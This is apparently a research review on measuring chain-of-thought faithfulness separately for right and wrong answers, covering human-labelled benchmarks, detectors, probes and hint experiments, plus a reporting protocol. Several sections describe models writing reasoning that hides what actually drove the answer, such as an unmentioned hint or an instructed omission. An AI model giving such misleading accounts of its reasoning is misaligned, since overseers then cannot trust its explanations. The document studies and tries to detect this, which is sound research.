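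## Written reasoning judged separately on right and wrong answers

Experiments with hints and planted steps cover only errors that researchers cause. To study the mistakes models make on their own, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had people label models' chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, then split those labels by whether the answer was right. Their reanalysis addresses whether written reasoning is less faithful on wrong answers and, separately, whether unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect on those answers.

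### How people labelled the reasoning

Shen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 378 questions step by step. The questions came from four sources: logic questions from the Chinese civil-service exam (LogiQA), factual questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra word problems (AQuA), and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

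Two specialists in language-model reasoning read each question, chain of thought and final answer. They were told not to judge whether the answer was correct. Reasoning with a factual or logical mistake still counted as faithful if it accurately described how the model reached its answer. The annotators looked for signs of two problems. In post-hoc reasoning, the model reaches an answer first and then writes steps to justify it. In a spurious chain, the steps don't lead to the answer, often because a necessary one is missing.

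The table gives an example of each combination. The two unfaithful examples come from the benchmark, and the two faithful ones are simple illustrations of the instructions.

| Answer | Reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | Asked for 12 × 3 + 4, a model writes 12 × 3 = 36, adds 4 and answers 40. |
| Wrong | Faithful | The model writes 12 × 3 = 38, adds 4 and answers 42. |
| Right | Unfaithful | Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and answered that it had not stood for anything. The annotators objected that it had overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. |
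| Wrong | Unfaithful | Asked for the main point of a passage on ancestor worship, a model stressed the need for better guidance and management. One option said exactly that, but the model chose another, about promoting traditional culture. The annotators objected to an unexplained leap. |

The "coma" label is hard to understand, because the steps lead to the answer and don't contradict one another. In another case, a model wrongly answered that the Irish are an ethnic group where people love dancing, and the annotators' only explanation was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They could only infer from the text whether the model had settled on its answer first, so the labels may partly measure plausibility. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues for this reason that human judgements of faithfulness may be unsound, even when they seem intuitive.

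Shen and colleagues report a final kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 between the two annotators, depending on the subject, where 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after the annotators had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. The high agreement shows that the annotators ended up applying the same criteria, but not that those criteria detect unfaithful reasoning.

### More unfaithful labels on wrong answers

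Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 labelled chains from the version of the benchmark that Shen and colleagues released in May 2026.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 789 right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| 514 wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Wrong answers made up 39% of all answers but 69% of those whose reasoning was labeled unfaithful. If the labels are accurate, reasoning was unfaithful 32 percentage points more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but more than half of the wrong answers still came from the reasoning the model stated.

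Until July 2026, the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who followed it would have concluded that unfaithful reasoning occurred mostly on right answers. Angdembay and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the codes with the stored answers. The 514 wrong answers include 105 for which the benchmark's software found no readable final answer. Without those, the unfaithful share of wrong answers would be about 51%.

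The counts in the original paper come from an earlier version with 1,183 chains. In that version, 204 of 393 wrong answers (52%) and 185 of 790 right ones (23%) were labeled unfaithful, so only 52% of the unfaithful labels were on wrong answers. The 69% figure therefore depends on the release, as Angdembay and colleagues point out, although the gap between the two rates was similar in both (28 points in the earlier version and 32 in the later one). A more worrying difference is that the number of right answers labeled unfaithful fell from 185 to 107, while the total number of right answers barely changed. The two versions don't contain exactly the same chains, but many labels probably changed as well.

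Difficulty could explain some of the gap. On the logic questions, Shen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in 18% of answers to easy questions and 38% of answers to hard ones, and models get hard questions wrong more often. Four models answered the same questions, so one could compare right and wrong answers to a single question, but neither team reports this comparison.

The mix of subjects is a less likely explanation, even though biomedical questions made up 29% of the wrong answers and only 1.5% of the right ones. Based on the counts in the original paper, about 49% of wrong answers on logic and algebra had reasoning labeled unfaithful, compared with 54% on the factual and biomedical questions, so the rate was also high in subjects that demand less knowledge.

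### Detectors on right and wrong answers

A detector of unfaithful reasoning can score well just by detecting wrong answers. On these data, calling every wrong answer unfaithful and every right answer faithful, without looking at the reasoning, would give an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Angdembay and colleagues therefore tested detectors separately on right and wrong answers, so that detecting errors couldn't improve their scores.

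Most of the detectors were automatic measures:

- Step removal measures how much the probability of the answer changes when each step is missing.
- Prefix instability measures how much the model's preferences among the answers change as the steps are added one at a time.
- The count of unsupported steps uses a separate language model to check whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps.
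- Argument shape measures, for example, how far back a step reaches for its premises.

The team also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They gave it the question, the options and the full response, but not the correct answer, and it rated how unfaithful the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | AUROC, right answers | AUROC, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.667 | 0.530 |
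| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Argument shape | 0.562 | 0.493 |
| Judge model | 0.830 | 0.679 |

"Reversed" means that a high score counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, although step removal was designed to treat it as a sign of faithful reasoning. The automatic measures cover 633 chains from Llama and Qwen, and the judge covers all 1,303.

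Three of the automatic measures had some success on right answers, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, but none did detectably better than guessing on wrong answers. There were only 270 wrong answers, and the 95% interval for step removal reached almost 0.60, so the test could have missed a weak signal. The count of unsupported steps worked on right answers mostly because longer chains have more such steps. The proportion of unsupported steps, which adjusts for length, did no better than guessing in either group.

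The judge was clearly better than the automatic measures in both groups, but it was also worse on wrong answers. Its AUROC fell only slightly on algebra, from 0.905 for right answers to 0.880 for wrong ones, but it fell from 0.799 to 0.624 on the logic questions and from 0.724 to 0.604 on the factual questions. A possible reason is that a reader can check whether each line of algebra leads to the next, whereas a false fact looks much the same in the text whether the model relied on it or invented it to support an answer it had already chosen.

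These results don't show how well a current judge would do. Angdembay and colleagues used one fixed prompt and a version of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, and a much stronger model's performance might drop less on wrong answers. The prompt also listed much the same signs of unfaithful reasoning that the annotators looked for, so the judge and annotators could agree about how the text reads and both be mistaken about what produced the answer.

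### Why removing steps can mislead

For a chain with T steps, the step-removal score is

score = (1/T) × sum over i of |P(answer with all steps) − P(answer without step i)|.

A high score means that the answer depends on many of the written steps, so its designers treat it as a sign of faithfulness. But against the human labels, higher scores tended to go with less faithful reasoning. When higher scores were counted as more faithful, the AUROC was 0.333 on right answers and 0.470 on wrong ones.

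Suppose a model solves 12 × 3 + 4 by writing "12 × 3 = 36" and then "36 + 4 = 40". If either line is missing, the model can still easily work out 40 from the question. Now suppose the model can't solve a harder problem, but a user suggests the answer 40. The model writes two steps that argue for 40 and doesn't mention the suggestion. The score uses only the question and the reasoning, not the suggestion, so only those two steps point to 40.

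| | Real solution | Argument for a suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(answer) with both steps | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| P(answer) without step 1 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| P(answer) without step 2 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The real solution scores near zero because the model can re-derive the answer, while the argument for the suggested answer scores high because the model can't re-derive that answer. The benchmark's averages fit this account. On right answers, faithful reasoning averaged 0.23 and unfaithful reasoning 0.41. On wrong answers, where the model presumably couldn't re-derive much, the averages were closer, at 0.37 and 0.40.

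Angdembay and colleagues offer this explanation as plausible but don't test it directly. One test would be to ask the models for answers without written reasoning. If the explanation is right, the reversal should appear mainly on questions the models can answer that way.

The labels and the score measure different things, so the reversal doesn't prove that the labels are right and the score is wrong. A low score shows that the model didn't need a step, but it may still have used the step when it was there. Similarly, deleting "refund" had no effect on the complaint classifier because "broken" was still in the message. The high score for the second argument is accurate in a narrow sense, since the written steps do make the answer more likely. But the reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves out the suggestion, and removing written steps can't reveal an omission.

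An older measure, proposed by researchers at Anthropic in 2023, has a related weakness. It counts reasoning as unfaithful if a model gives the same answer with and without it. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied this measure to Llama 2 and two other model families. Some weak models got high unfaithfulness scores only because they favoured one answer letter whether or not they reasoned first. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. Accuracy then explained 74% of the variation in the scores, up from 2.5%, and the more accurate models appeared less faithful. Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may already hold the information that the written steps contain and not need to spell it out.

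Some of that 74% may come from the correction. With four options, a model that always answers correctly will pick the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time. The correction therefore multiplies its score by four, while a model that always picks "A" keeps the same score. Bentham and colleagues compared whole models, not the right and wrong answers of one model. But their objection also applies within a single model, because a measure that penalises reasoning the model doesn't need will tend to make right answers look less faithful, the opposite of what the human labels show.

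### Looking for unfaithful errors inside the model

Because the automatic measures failed on wrong answers, Angdembay and colleagues also tried probes, simple classifiers that in this case predict the human label from a model's internal activity. They ran each finished chain through the model that had written it and recorded the activity at the end.

The results differed between the two open models. On Llama's wrong answers, a probe distinguished faithful from unfaithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.67, but on Qwen's it reached only 0.55, which could be chance. On right answers, the probe worked for Qwen (0.70). Llama's score was higher (0.76), but it was based on only 26 unfaithful chains and wasn't statistically significant. Probes trained on right answers did not clearly work on wrong ones, or vice versa.

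Angdembay and colleagues suggest that unfaithful errors and after-the-fact justifications of right answers may be different phenomena. But the samples were small, so the probes could also have missed something the two have in common.

On Llama's 144 wrong answers, a simple combination of the judge and the probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the judge alone. The annotators saw only the text, so a probe that predicts their labels might be responding to features of the text rather than to how the model reached its answers. The model's activity would reflect those features because it had just processed the whole chain. A simple text classifier failed on the same answers, but that shows only that any such features are too subtle for that classifier.

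To check whether Llama's activity influences its answers, the researchers pushed it in the direction that separates unfaithful from faithful chains. At the strongest setting, this changed 22% of 51 answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. When they pushed the opposite way, the random direction changed slightly more answers than the separating direction did. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak.

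#### Unfaithful reasoning made with hints

The team also built a test set whose labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. They gave Llama and Qwen mathematics problems and kept the reasoning behind right answers as genuine. When a model answered wrongly, they asked again and suggested the correct option, saying they thought it was the answer but weren't sure. If the model switched to that option and its reasoning didn't mention the suggestion, they labelled the reasoning unfaithful. This produced 185 unfaithful chains of reasoning for Llama and 70 for Qwen.

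On this set, step removal again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen in the intended direction. That supports the re-derivation account but isn't independent evidence for it, because the genuine chains all come from problems the model could solve by itself, where the account predicts low scores.

Many of the labels may also be wrong. When the researchers gave Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them on a single attempt. It failed both of two further attempts on only 47 of the 185 problems. The hint therefore may not have caused many of the switches, a difficulty that also affected the right hints in the Redwood experiments.

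Llama's probe, trained on the hint set, carried over somewhat to the human-labelled wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62 across the model's layers, but not clearly to the right ones (0.56). This is odd because every answer in the hint set was right. A probe given only the questions didn't carry over at all, so problem difficulty probably isn't the reason. With Qwen, the probe trained on mathematics didn't carry over to wrong answers, though one trained on logic questions may have. Angdembay and colleagues don't know what the hint chains and the unfaithful errors have in common.

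They also produced unfaithful reasoning more directly, by giving models the correct answer and telling them to justify it. Probes detected this reasoning in all seven models they tried, but those probes did not predict the human labels at all. A detector trained on such examples could get good test results and still miss the unfaithful reasoning that people identify in ordinary answers.

Both constructed sets contain only right answers, so they can't show whether reasoning is less faithful on errors. The reanalysis depends entirely on the annotators for that.

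### Did the annotators know which answers were wrong?

Some of the 32-point gap could come from the labelling. The annotators were two specialists who saw each final answer, so they could presumably often tell whether it was right. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong may look harder for a flaw in the reasoning. In the ancestor-worship example, the leap to the chosen option is easiest to notice for a reader who knows that another option is correct.

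Angdembay and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply to it in three ways:

- The benchmark has a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, and the detectors showed the same difference between right and wrong answers when the team used it.
- The reversal of step removal and the success of the probes both recurred on the hint set, which had no annotators.
- If the labels on wrong answers were only an artefact, a probe should not have been able to predict them.

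The yes-or-no label doesn't help much, because it comes from the same annotators and agrees with the original codes in 95.7% of cases. The hint set supports the findings about step removal and probes but doesn't show how often errors are unfaithful. The last reply and the judge's AUROC of 0.679 both show that the labels on wrong answers aren't pure noise. But the labels could still be biased, and a probe can learn a consistent bias as easily as a real difference. Angdembay and colleagues accept that their figures on where unfaithful reasoning occurs apply only to this benchmark's annotations.

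Less reliable labels could also explain why detection looks harder on wrong answers. If the judge were equally good on right and wrong answers, but about 23% of the faithful labels and 23% of the unfaithful labels on wrong answers were random mistakes, its measured AUROC on wrong answers would fall from 0.830 to 0.679. That error rate is high for annotators who agreed so closely, but they settled their disagreements by discussion, and the number of unfaithful right answers changed greatly between releases. A newer detector from the same group, in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), also uses these labels as its standard, so any problem with them would affect its scores too.

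Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, did not use annotators. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked operations, edited part of each problem's structure, and used a program to calculate the new correct answer. A model passed if its answer changed to match. GLM-5.3 passed 7.4 percentage points more often on the problems it had originally solved than on all 1,000 problems together, so the difference between solved and unsolved problems must be larger. The gap was in the same direction for all four model deployments they tested. About 43% of GLM-5.3's gap was associated with the number of operations in the problem.

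This agrees with the human labels, but the test measures arithmetic skill as well as faithfulness. A model that follows its written steps but is bad at arithmetic may fail the original problem and then fail the edited one in the same way. It would be counted as non-compliant on its errors even though its reasoning faithfully described a poor calculation.

### A measure that tracks uncertainty more than error

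A study from November 2026 found no such clear pattern. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used neither annotators nor edited problems. They had a strong language model identify which earlier steps each step needs as support. They then measured how far the original model's predictions depended on those supporting steps, and how much further they depended on the rest of the earlier text:

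unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the supporting steps / total dependence on earlier steps.

For example, the final answer might need only step 4. If the model's prediction of the answer depends on the earlier steps by 2 units in total, and step 4 accounts for 1.8 of them, the answer's unfaithfulness is 0.2 / 2, or 10%. A score for the whole response adds up the dependence over every step and the answer.

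Liu and colleagues tested the measure by telling a model that an expert endorsed the answer it had already given, and instructing it not to mention the endorsement. For Qwen3-30B, the unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2. The changes are small but in the expected direction.

They then compared the scores with the model's uncertainty about its answer, using a rank correlation, and with whether the answer was wrong, using Cliff's delta. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse, so zero means neither group tends to score higher. The table gives the range over the models tested on each dataset. The third dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has questions that require combining several facts.

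| Dataset | Uncertainty and unfaithful answer | Error and unfaithful answer | Error and unfaithful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 4 models | 0.38 to 0.64 | −0.12 to 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Omni-MATH-2, 2 models | 0.73 to 0.80 | −0.12 to 0.11 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 4 models | 0.33 to 0.60 | −0.03 to 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.18 |

The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose with uncertainty in every case, but its link with errors was weak and changed direction between models. Liu and colleagues conclude that unfaithfulness has no consistent relationship with correctness. That is fair overall, but in mathematics, the unfaithfulness of the whole response was slightly higher on wrong answers in all six combinations of model and dataset. On the multi-hop questions, it was lower on wrong answers for three of the four models.

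The human labels in FaithCoT-Bench imply a stronger link. For a yes-or-no label, Cliff's delta is the difference between the two rates, which is 0.32, compared with at most 0.22 for whole responses here. The models and questions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect such a gap if the annotators had been harsher on answers they knew to be wrong, or if the two methods measure different kinds of unfaithfulness.

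Part of the link with uncertainty probably comes from the measure itself. If a model is certain of its answer with or without the text beyond the supporting steps, hiding that text can't change its prediction much, so the measured dependence on it has to be small. An uncertain prediction can change more. Deletion tests have a similar problem, because a prediction that starts with high confidence can lose more of it.

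Uncertainty could also help explain the gap in the human labels. Models are usually less certain when they are wrong, and an uncertain model may write a weaker argument for whatever it picks. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal uncertainty would separate the effects of uncertainty and error, but neither Shen and colleagues nor Angdembay and colleagues report such a comparison.

The measure used by Liu and colleagues also misses some unfaithful errors, because it counts only how much the answer depends on earlier written steps. Suppose a model is asked whether 1.2 m or 110 cm is longer. It writes out a conversion from metres to centimetres, but answers "110 cm" directly from the question because 110 is a much larger number than 1.2. The answer then hardly depends on the written steps, so the measure has very little dependence to divide between supporting steps and the rest. The score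 could be high or low, even though the written reasoning would misstate why the model made the error.

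## How to report explanation quality by correctness

Researchers can't compare explanations of right and wrong answers unless they score both. Some influential evaluations scored only the explanations of right answers, and parts of some recent benchmarks still do.

### Evaluations that leave out the errors

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu et al. (2018) trained a model to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain its answer in writing. They graded its explanations for the first 100 test examples by hand. The model chose the right label on 80 of these, and the published score of 34.7% correct explanations covers only those 80. They left out the other 20, reasoning that the model writes its explanation to fit the label it has chosen and so can't give a correct explanation for a wrong label.

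*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, made a similar choice. Its explanation score is an average over correctly answered questions, and its overall score is

overall score = accuracy × explanation score.

This is the same as giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero. The benchmark's creators describe this as a simplification.

Scoring explanations only when the answer is right makes sense for grading justifications, since a wrong answer has no sound justification, but not for measuring faithfulness. In one case, the model that Camburu and colleagues trained missed that someone was facing the camera, so it chose the wrong label and gave an explanation that was otherwise correct. A developer could learn from that explanation, but a score limited to right answers ignores it. Two models with 70% accuracy and an explanation score of 0.8 on their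 right answers both get 0.56 overall, even if one accurately explains its mistakes and the other gives false reasons for them.

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 vary in how they treat a model's errors. Part of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests claims about what a model represents internally, such as the carried 1 in an addition. This part drops every example where the model gets either the original or the altered version wrong. Gemma-2 2B solves only 65% of the addition problems, so the filter should remove at least a third of them. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension, but they argue that a mechanistic analysis is generally meaningful only if the model can do the task well. A model that can't add may have no addition mechanism to find, but something in it still produces the wrong sums.

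Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers on chains of thought to see which outputs researchers had scored. In one paper, researchers measured the importance of reasoning steps using only right answers on exam questions, but a balance of right and wrong answers on mathematics problems. Another paper's search for shortcuts in competition mathematics used only right answers. Pan and Pan didn't choose the papers at random, so their review can't show how common it is to score only right answers.

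Excluding errors can be reasonable as an extra check. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares heatmaps for four kinds of image classifier, then repeats the comparison on the 140 of 198 images that all four classified correctly. The ranking stayed the same, so differences in accuracy probably didn't cause it. Other filters can be used in the same way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of language models' behaviour by experiment. Its main analysis leaves out vague claims, which make up a third to two thirds of the total, but the researchers reached the same main conclusions when they included every claim.

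At least one study, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), already reports results separately for right and wrong answers. It evaluates eight attribution methods on questions about images. In one test, the researchers revealed parts of the input in order of importance, and a higher score was better. The best method scored 0.603 on right answers and 0.591 on wrong ones. AttnLRP scored slightly higher on wrong answers (0.572) than on right ones (0.560).

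Leaving out errors hardly changes the average when they are rare, but the effect is easier to see when a model errs often. In the arithmetic test by Pan and Pan, GLM-5.3 got 48.5% of the original problems wrong. It passed the test on 58% of the problems it had originally solved and 43% of those it had not, so a score based only on solved problems would have hidden the 15-point gap.

Fairness researchers have set a precedent for separate reporting by comparing explanation quality across demographic groups, such as men and women, because a good average can hide poor explanations for a minority. Differences in error rates can also affect these comparisons. Suppose explanations are faithful on 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones in every group. If the model errs on 5% of one group and 25% of another, 88% of its explanations will be faithful for the first group and 80% for the second. An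 audit by group alone would show this gap, but not that the different error rates caused it.

### A protocol for separate reporting

Zhang and colleagues recommend several checks for circuits, and most of them also suit other explanations.

#### Sort the outputs first

Before generating any explanations, researchers should run the full model, save its outputs and sort them into right and wrong. They should then use the same two sets for every explanation method and setting. Otherwise, one method may seem better only because it was tested on errors that were easier to explain.

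Self-explanations need extra care because asking a model for an explanation can change its answer. When the explanation comes after the answer, researchers can save the answer before asking for the explanation. If the reasoning comes first, they need to save the whole response and compare prompts cautiously, since each prompt may produce different errors.

Missing answers should form a separate category. In the main run by Pan and Pan, GLM-5.3 gave no usable response in 72 cases, 41 of them on problems counted as wrong. Treating these as failures instead of excluding them made the model look slightly less faithful on errors. Checking the right and wrong labels against the stored answers also helps. Angdembay and colleagues did this and found that the FaithCoT-Bench documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong.

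#### State the target

A report should specify whether an explanation is about the model's answer, the correct answer or the choice between the two. *PhaseWin* (2026), which introduces a method for attributing image classifications, reports results for misclassified images in separate tables and uses the model's wrong prediction as the target. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also explains the predicted class, because the correct one is unknown when a model is in use.

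For a contrastive explanation, researchers should choose the alternative by the same rule whether the model was right or wrong, such as always using the model's second choice. If they used the correct answer as the alternative for errors and the second choice for right answers, the two sets of explanations would differ in what they were about as well as in whether the model was correct.

#### Score against the model's own output

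Faithfulness depends on what the model did, so the correct label should play no part in the score. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that doesn't use the label. The researchers inserted words into the input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether its new explanation mentioned any of those words. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit and the second "a tall person in a suit". The model answered that the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model answered that the sentences contradicted each other, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

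The test doesn't require a correct label, but sorting its results by correctness does, and the original label may no longer apply. In this example, "blue" makes the second sentence contradict the first, so the model's new answer is right even though its explanation is unfaithful.

On inputs the model gets wrong, circuits and other explanations that produce an answer should be required to give the same wrong answer as the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest also reporting how often the circuit gives the right answer and how often it gives a different wrong one. A circuit that mostly gives the right answer probably lacks whatever misled the model. One that gives many other wrong answers may be a poor copy of the model.

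#### Separate kinds of error

An average over all errors can also hide differences between kinds of error. For a detector, reporting an absent object is a different mistake from missing a real one, and an arithmetic slip differs from a missing fact. Tan and colleagues, for instance, could explain most of the instruction-following failures they checked but fewer than a third of the mathematical ones. Researchers should choose the categories before they see any explanation scores, because otherwise they could define them around whatever the method happened to explain well. Thirty errors are too few for more than two or three categories.

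#### Compare with random explanations

Random explanations show how well a method could do by chance. Mueller and colleagues made random circuits by giving every connection in a model a random importance score. On the indirect-object task, these circuits had an average distance from GPT-2 small of 0.75, where 0 is best, compared with 0.03 for circuits found with EAP-IG.

The comparison with a random baseline has to be separate for right and wrong answers, because wrong answers may be easier to change. Suppose that removing the words an explanation ranks highest changes 60% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, while removing random words changes 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The explanation beats chance by 50 points on right answers but only 30 on wrong ones, even though the raw rates make it look better on errors. A random baseline also helps to correct for differences in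 starting confidence.

#### Match on margin and difficulty

Researchers should pair each error with a correct answer that has a similar margin and comes from a similarly hard question, then report the gap in explanation quality with and without this matching. Matching on margin alone narrowed some of the gaps that Zhang and colleagues found and left others almost unchanged.

Pan and Pan's published counts show the effect of difficulty. Their problems had 1 to 11 editable operations, and GLM-5.3 made more mistakes on the longer ones. If its right answers had the same mix of lengths as its wrong answers, the pass rate on right answers would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the gap between right and wrong answers would shrink from 15 points to 10. But the number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 passed more often on problems with 11 operations (55%) than on those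 with 3 (38%).

The unmatched gap is a useful result in its own right, not a mistake that matching corrects. A matched comparison tests whether explanations are worse on errors than on correct answers with similar margins and question difficulty. A developer debugging a model also needs to know how good the explanations are on the errors it actually makes, most of which may be close calls on hard questions. Even if thin margins cause both the errors and the bad explanations, the developer still has to work with bad explanations.

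Matching can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. For example, a model that has lost track of a problem may write a long, rambling solution, so matching on length would select the errors with unusually tidy reasoning. Matching on properties of the question is safer, because the error can't have changed them.

#### Test the measure in each set

A measure that works on right answers may fail on wrong ones, or it may fail on both. The step-removal score, for example, was lower for reasoning that humans had labelled faithful than for unfaithful reasoning. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the usual score for circuits by comparing pairs of equal size. They checked whether the higher-scoring circuit also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts. For circuits from four search methods, the higher-scoring circuit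 did so less often than the other in 13–24% of pairs.

They averaged over right and wrong answers, and each of their test sets had only 100 prompts. GPT-2 small gets about 1% of indirect-object prompts wrong, so each set would contain about one error. With a larger set, researchers could repeat the test on errors alone. They could start with a circuit that reproduces many of the errors, replace 5%, 20% and then 50% of its connections with random ones, and check whether the score falls as the circuit reproduces fewer errors.

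To test a measure of whether written reasons are faithful, researchers can plant a known cause, such as a hint, and check that the measure gives a lower score to explanations that omit it. They would need hints towards both right and wrong answers.

### How many errors are enough?

If an explanation matches the model on a share p of n outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

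A model with a 3% error rate makes about 30 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the explanations match half of those errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 30), or about 18 percentage points, so the true match rate could be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If the explanations match 90% of the 970 correct outputs, the margin for that rate is only about 2 points, but the margin for the gap between the two rates is still √(18² + 2²), or about 18 points.

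To bring the margin on errors down to 5 points, researchers need

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 385 errors.

Collecting enough errors takes about 12,800 outputs at a 3% error rate and 38,500 at 1%. The model has to answer all the questions, but researchers don't have to explain every answer. They can explain all the errors and a random sample of the right answers, as Zhang and colleagues did on the indirect-object task. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but perhaps not the kinds of error the model makes in ordinary use.

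The simple margin-of-error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an explanation matches none of 30 errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, while a better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 0–11%. Zhang and colleagues left out two benchmark tasks on which the model made only seven and five errors. Even if a circuit had reproduced all five, its true reproduction rate could have been as low as 57%.

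The formulas also assume that the errors are independent. If one badly worded template causes 20 of the 30 errors, the sample is much less informative than it looks. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related outputs when they calculate the interval. Angdembay and colleagues did this because the four models in their data had answered the same questions. It made little difference to the interval for the judge model's AUROC on wrong answers, which went from 0.633–0.721 to 0.633–0.726.

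### A filled-in example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 12,800 questions with four options each and gets 384 wrong. Researchers run a circuit on every error and on 2,000 randomly chosen right answers, and count how often it picks the same option as the model. They do the same with random circuits of equal size. They also match errors with right answers on margin and difficulty, and find matches for 300 of the errors.

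| Set | Outputs | Circuit agrees with model (95% interval) | Random circuits agree | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 2,000 | 92% (91–93) | 40% | 52 points |
| Errors | 384 | 55% (50–60) | 30% | 25 points |
| Gap | | 37 points (32–42) | 10 points | 27 points |
| Matched right answers | 300 | 70% (65–75) | 34% | 36 points |
| Matched errors | 300 | 58% (52–64) | 31% | 27 points |
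| Matched gap | | 12 points (4–20) | 3 points | 9 points |

The circuit would agree with the model about 91% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show the 37-point gap between right answers and errors. About two thirds of the gap disappears when errors are compared with right answers to similarly close and hard questions, so the circuit seems to do badly on such questions in general. It still does somewhat worse on errors than on the matched right answers.

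The report should list the 84 errors without a partner separately, because the matched gap leaves them out and the circuit reproduced them less often than the matched errors. It reproduced 211 of all 384 errors and 174 (58%) of the 300 matched ones, so it reproduced only 37 (44%) of the other 84.

Suppose the circuit gave the right answer on 127 of the model's 384 errors and a wrong answer different from the model's on 46. Counting any wrong answer as agreement would raise the circuit's score on errors from 55% to 67%.

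### When the correct answer is disputed

Sorting by correctness depends on reliable labels, and when errors are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort the measured faithfulness on errors. Suppose a model makes 30 real errors in 1,000 outputs, and 10 of its correct answers are mislabeled as wrong. A quarter of the error set then consists of correct answers. If explanations are faithful on 90% of correct answers and 50% of real errors, the measured rate on errors will be 60%, and the measured gap will be 30 points instead of the true 40.

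Label mistakes can be far more common than that. *e-ViL* started from a dataset in which "neutral" meant that a picture neither confirmed nor ruled out a statement. The original labels came from captions. One caption mentioned only a man and woman getting married, so the statement that they were inside a church was labelled neutral, although other captions showed the wedding was outdoors. When people relabelled the neutral examples in the validation and test sets for *e-ViL*, 39% of the labels changed.

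Open-ended answers are even harder to grade, because the reference may list only some of the acceptable ones. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gives examples from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Some answers counted as wrong were valid, or more specific than the reference. If the reference is "soup" and the model answers "tomato soup", an exact comparison marks a correct answer as wrong.

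People can judge such answers instead, but they shouldn't see the explanation, which might persuade them that a wrong answer is right. Different people should judge the explanation, ideally without being told whether the answer was correct. If the judges disagree about whether some answers are correct, researchers can calculate the gap twice, counting those answers first as right and then as wrong. If both results support the same conclusion, the disagreement doesn't matter much.

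A long answer may contain nine true statements and one false one. Labeling the whole answer wrong would mix explanations of the true statements with explanations of the false one, so it is better to score each statement separately. Statements from the same answer aren't independent, though, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole answers.

### When nobody knows whether the answer is right

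Once a model is in use, its answers don't come with labels, so the model's uncertainty has to stand in for correctness. If a new answer has an estimated probability p of being wrong, then

expected explanation quality = (1 − p) × quality on right answers + p × quality on errors.

Suppose explanations were faithful on 90% of right answers and 50% of errors in a labelled test. The expected rate of faithful explanations would be 88% for answers with a 5% chance of being wrong and 74% for answers with a 40% chance. These figures depend on how accurately the chance of error is estimated. They also assume that the 90% and 50% rates are the same however uncertain the answer is, so researchers should measure both rates at several levels of uncertainty.

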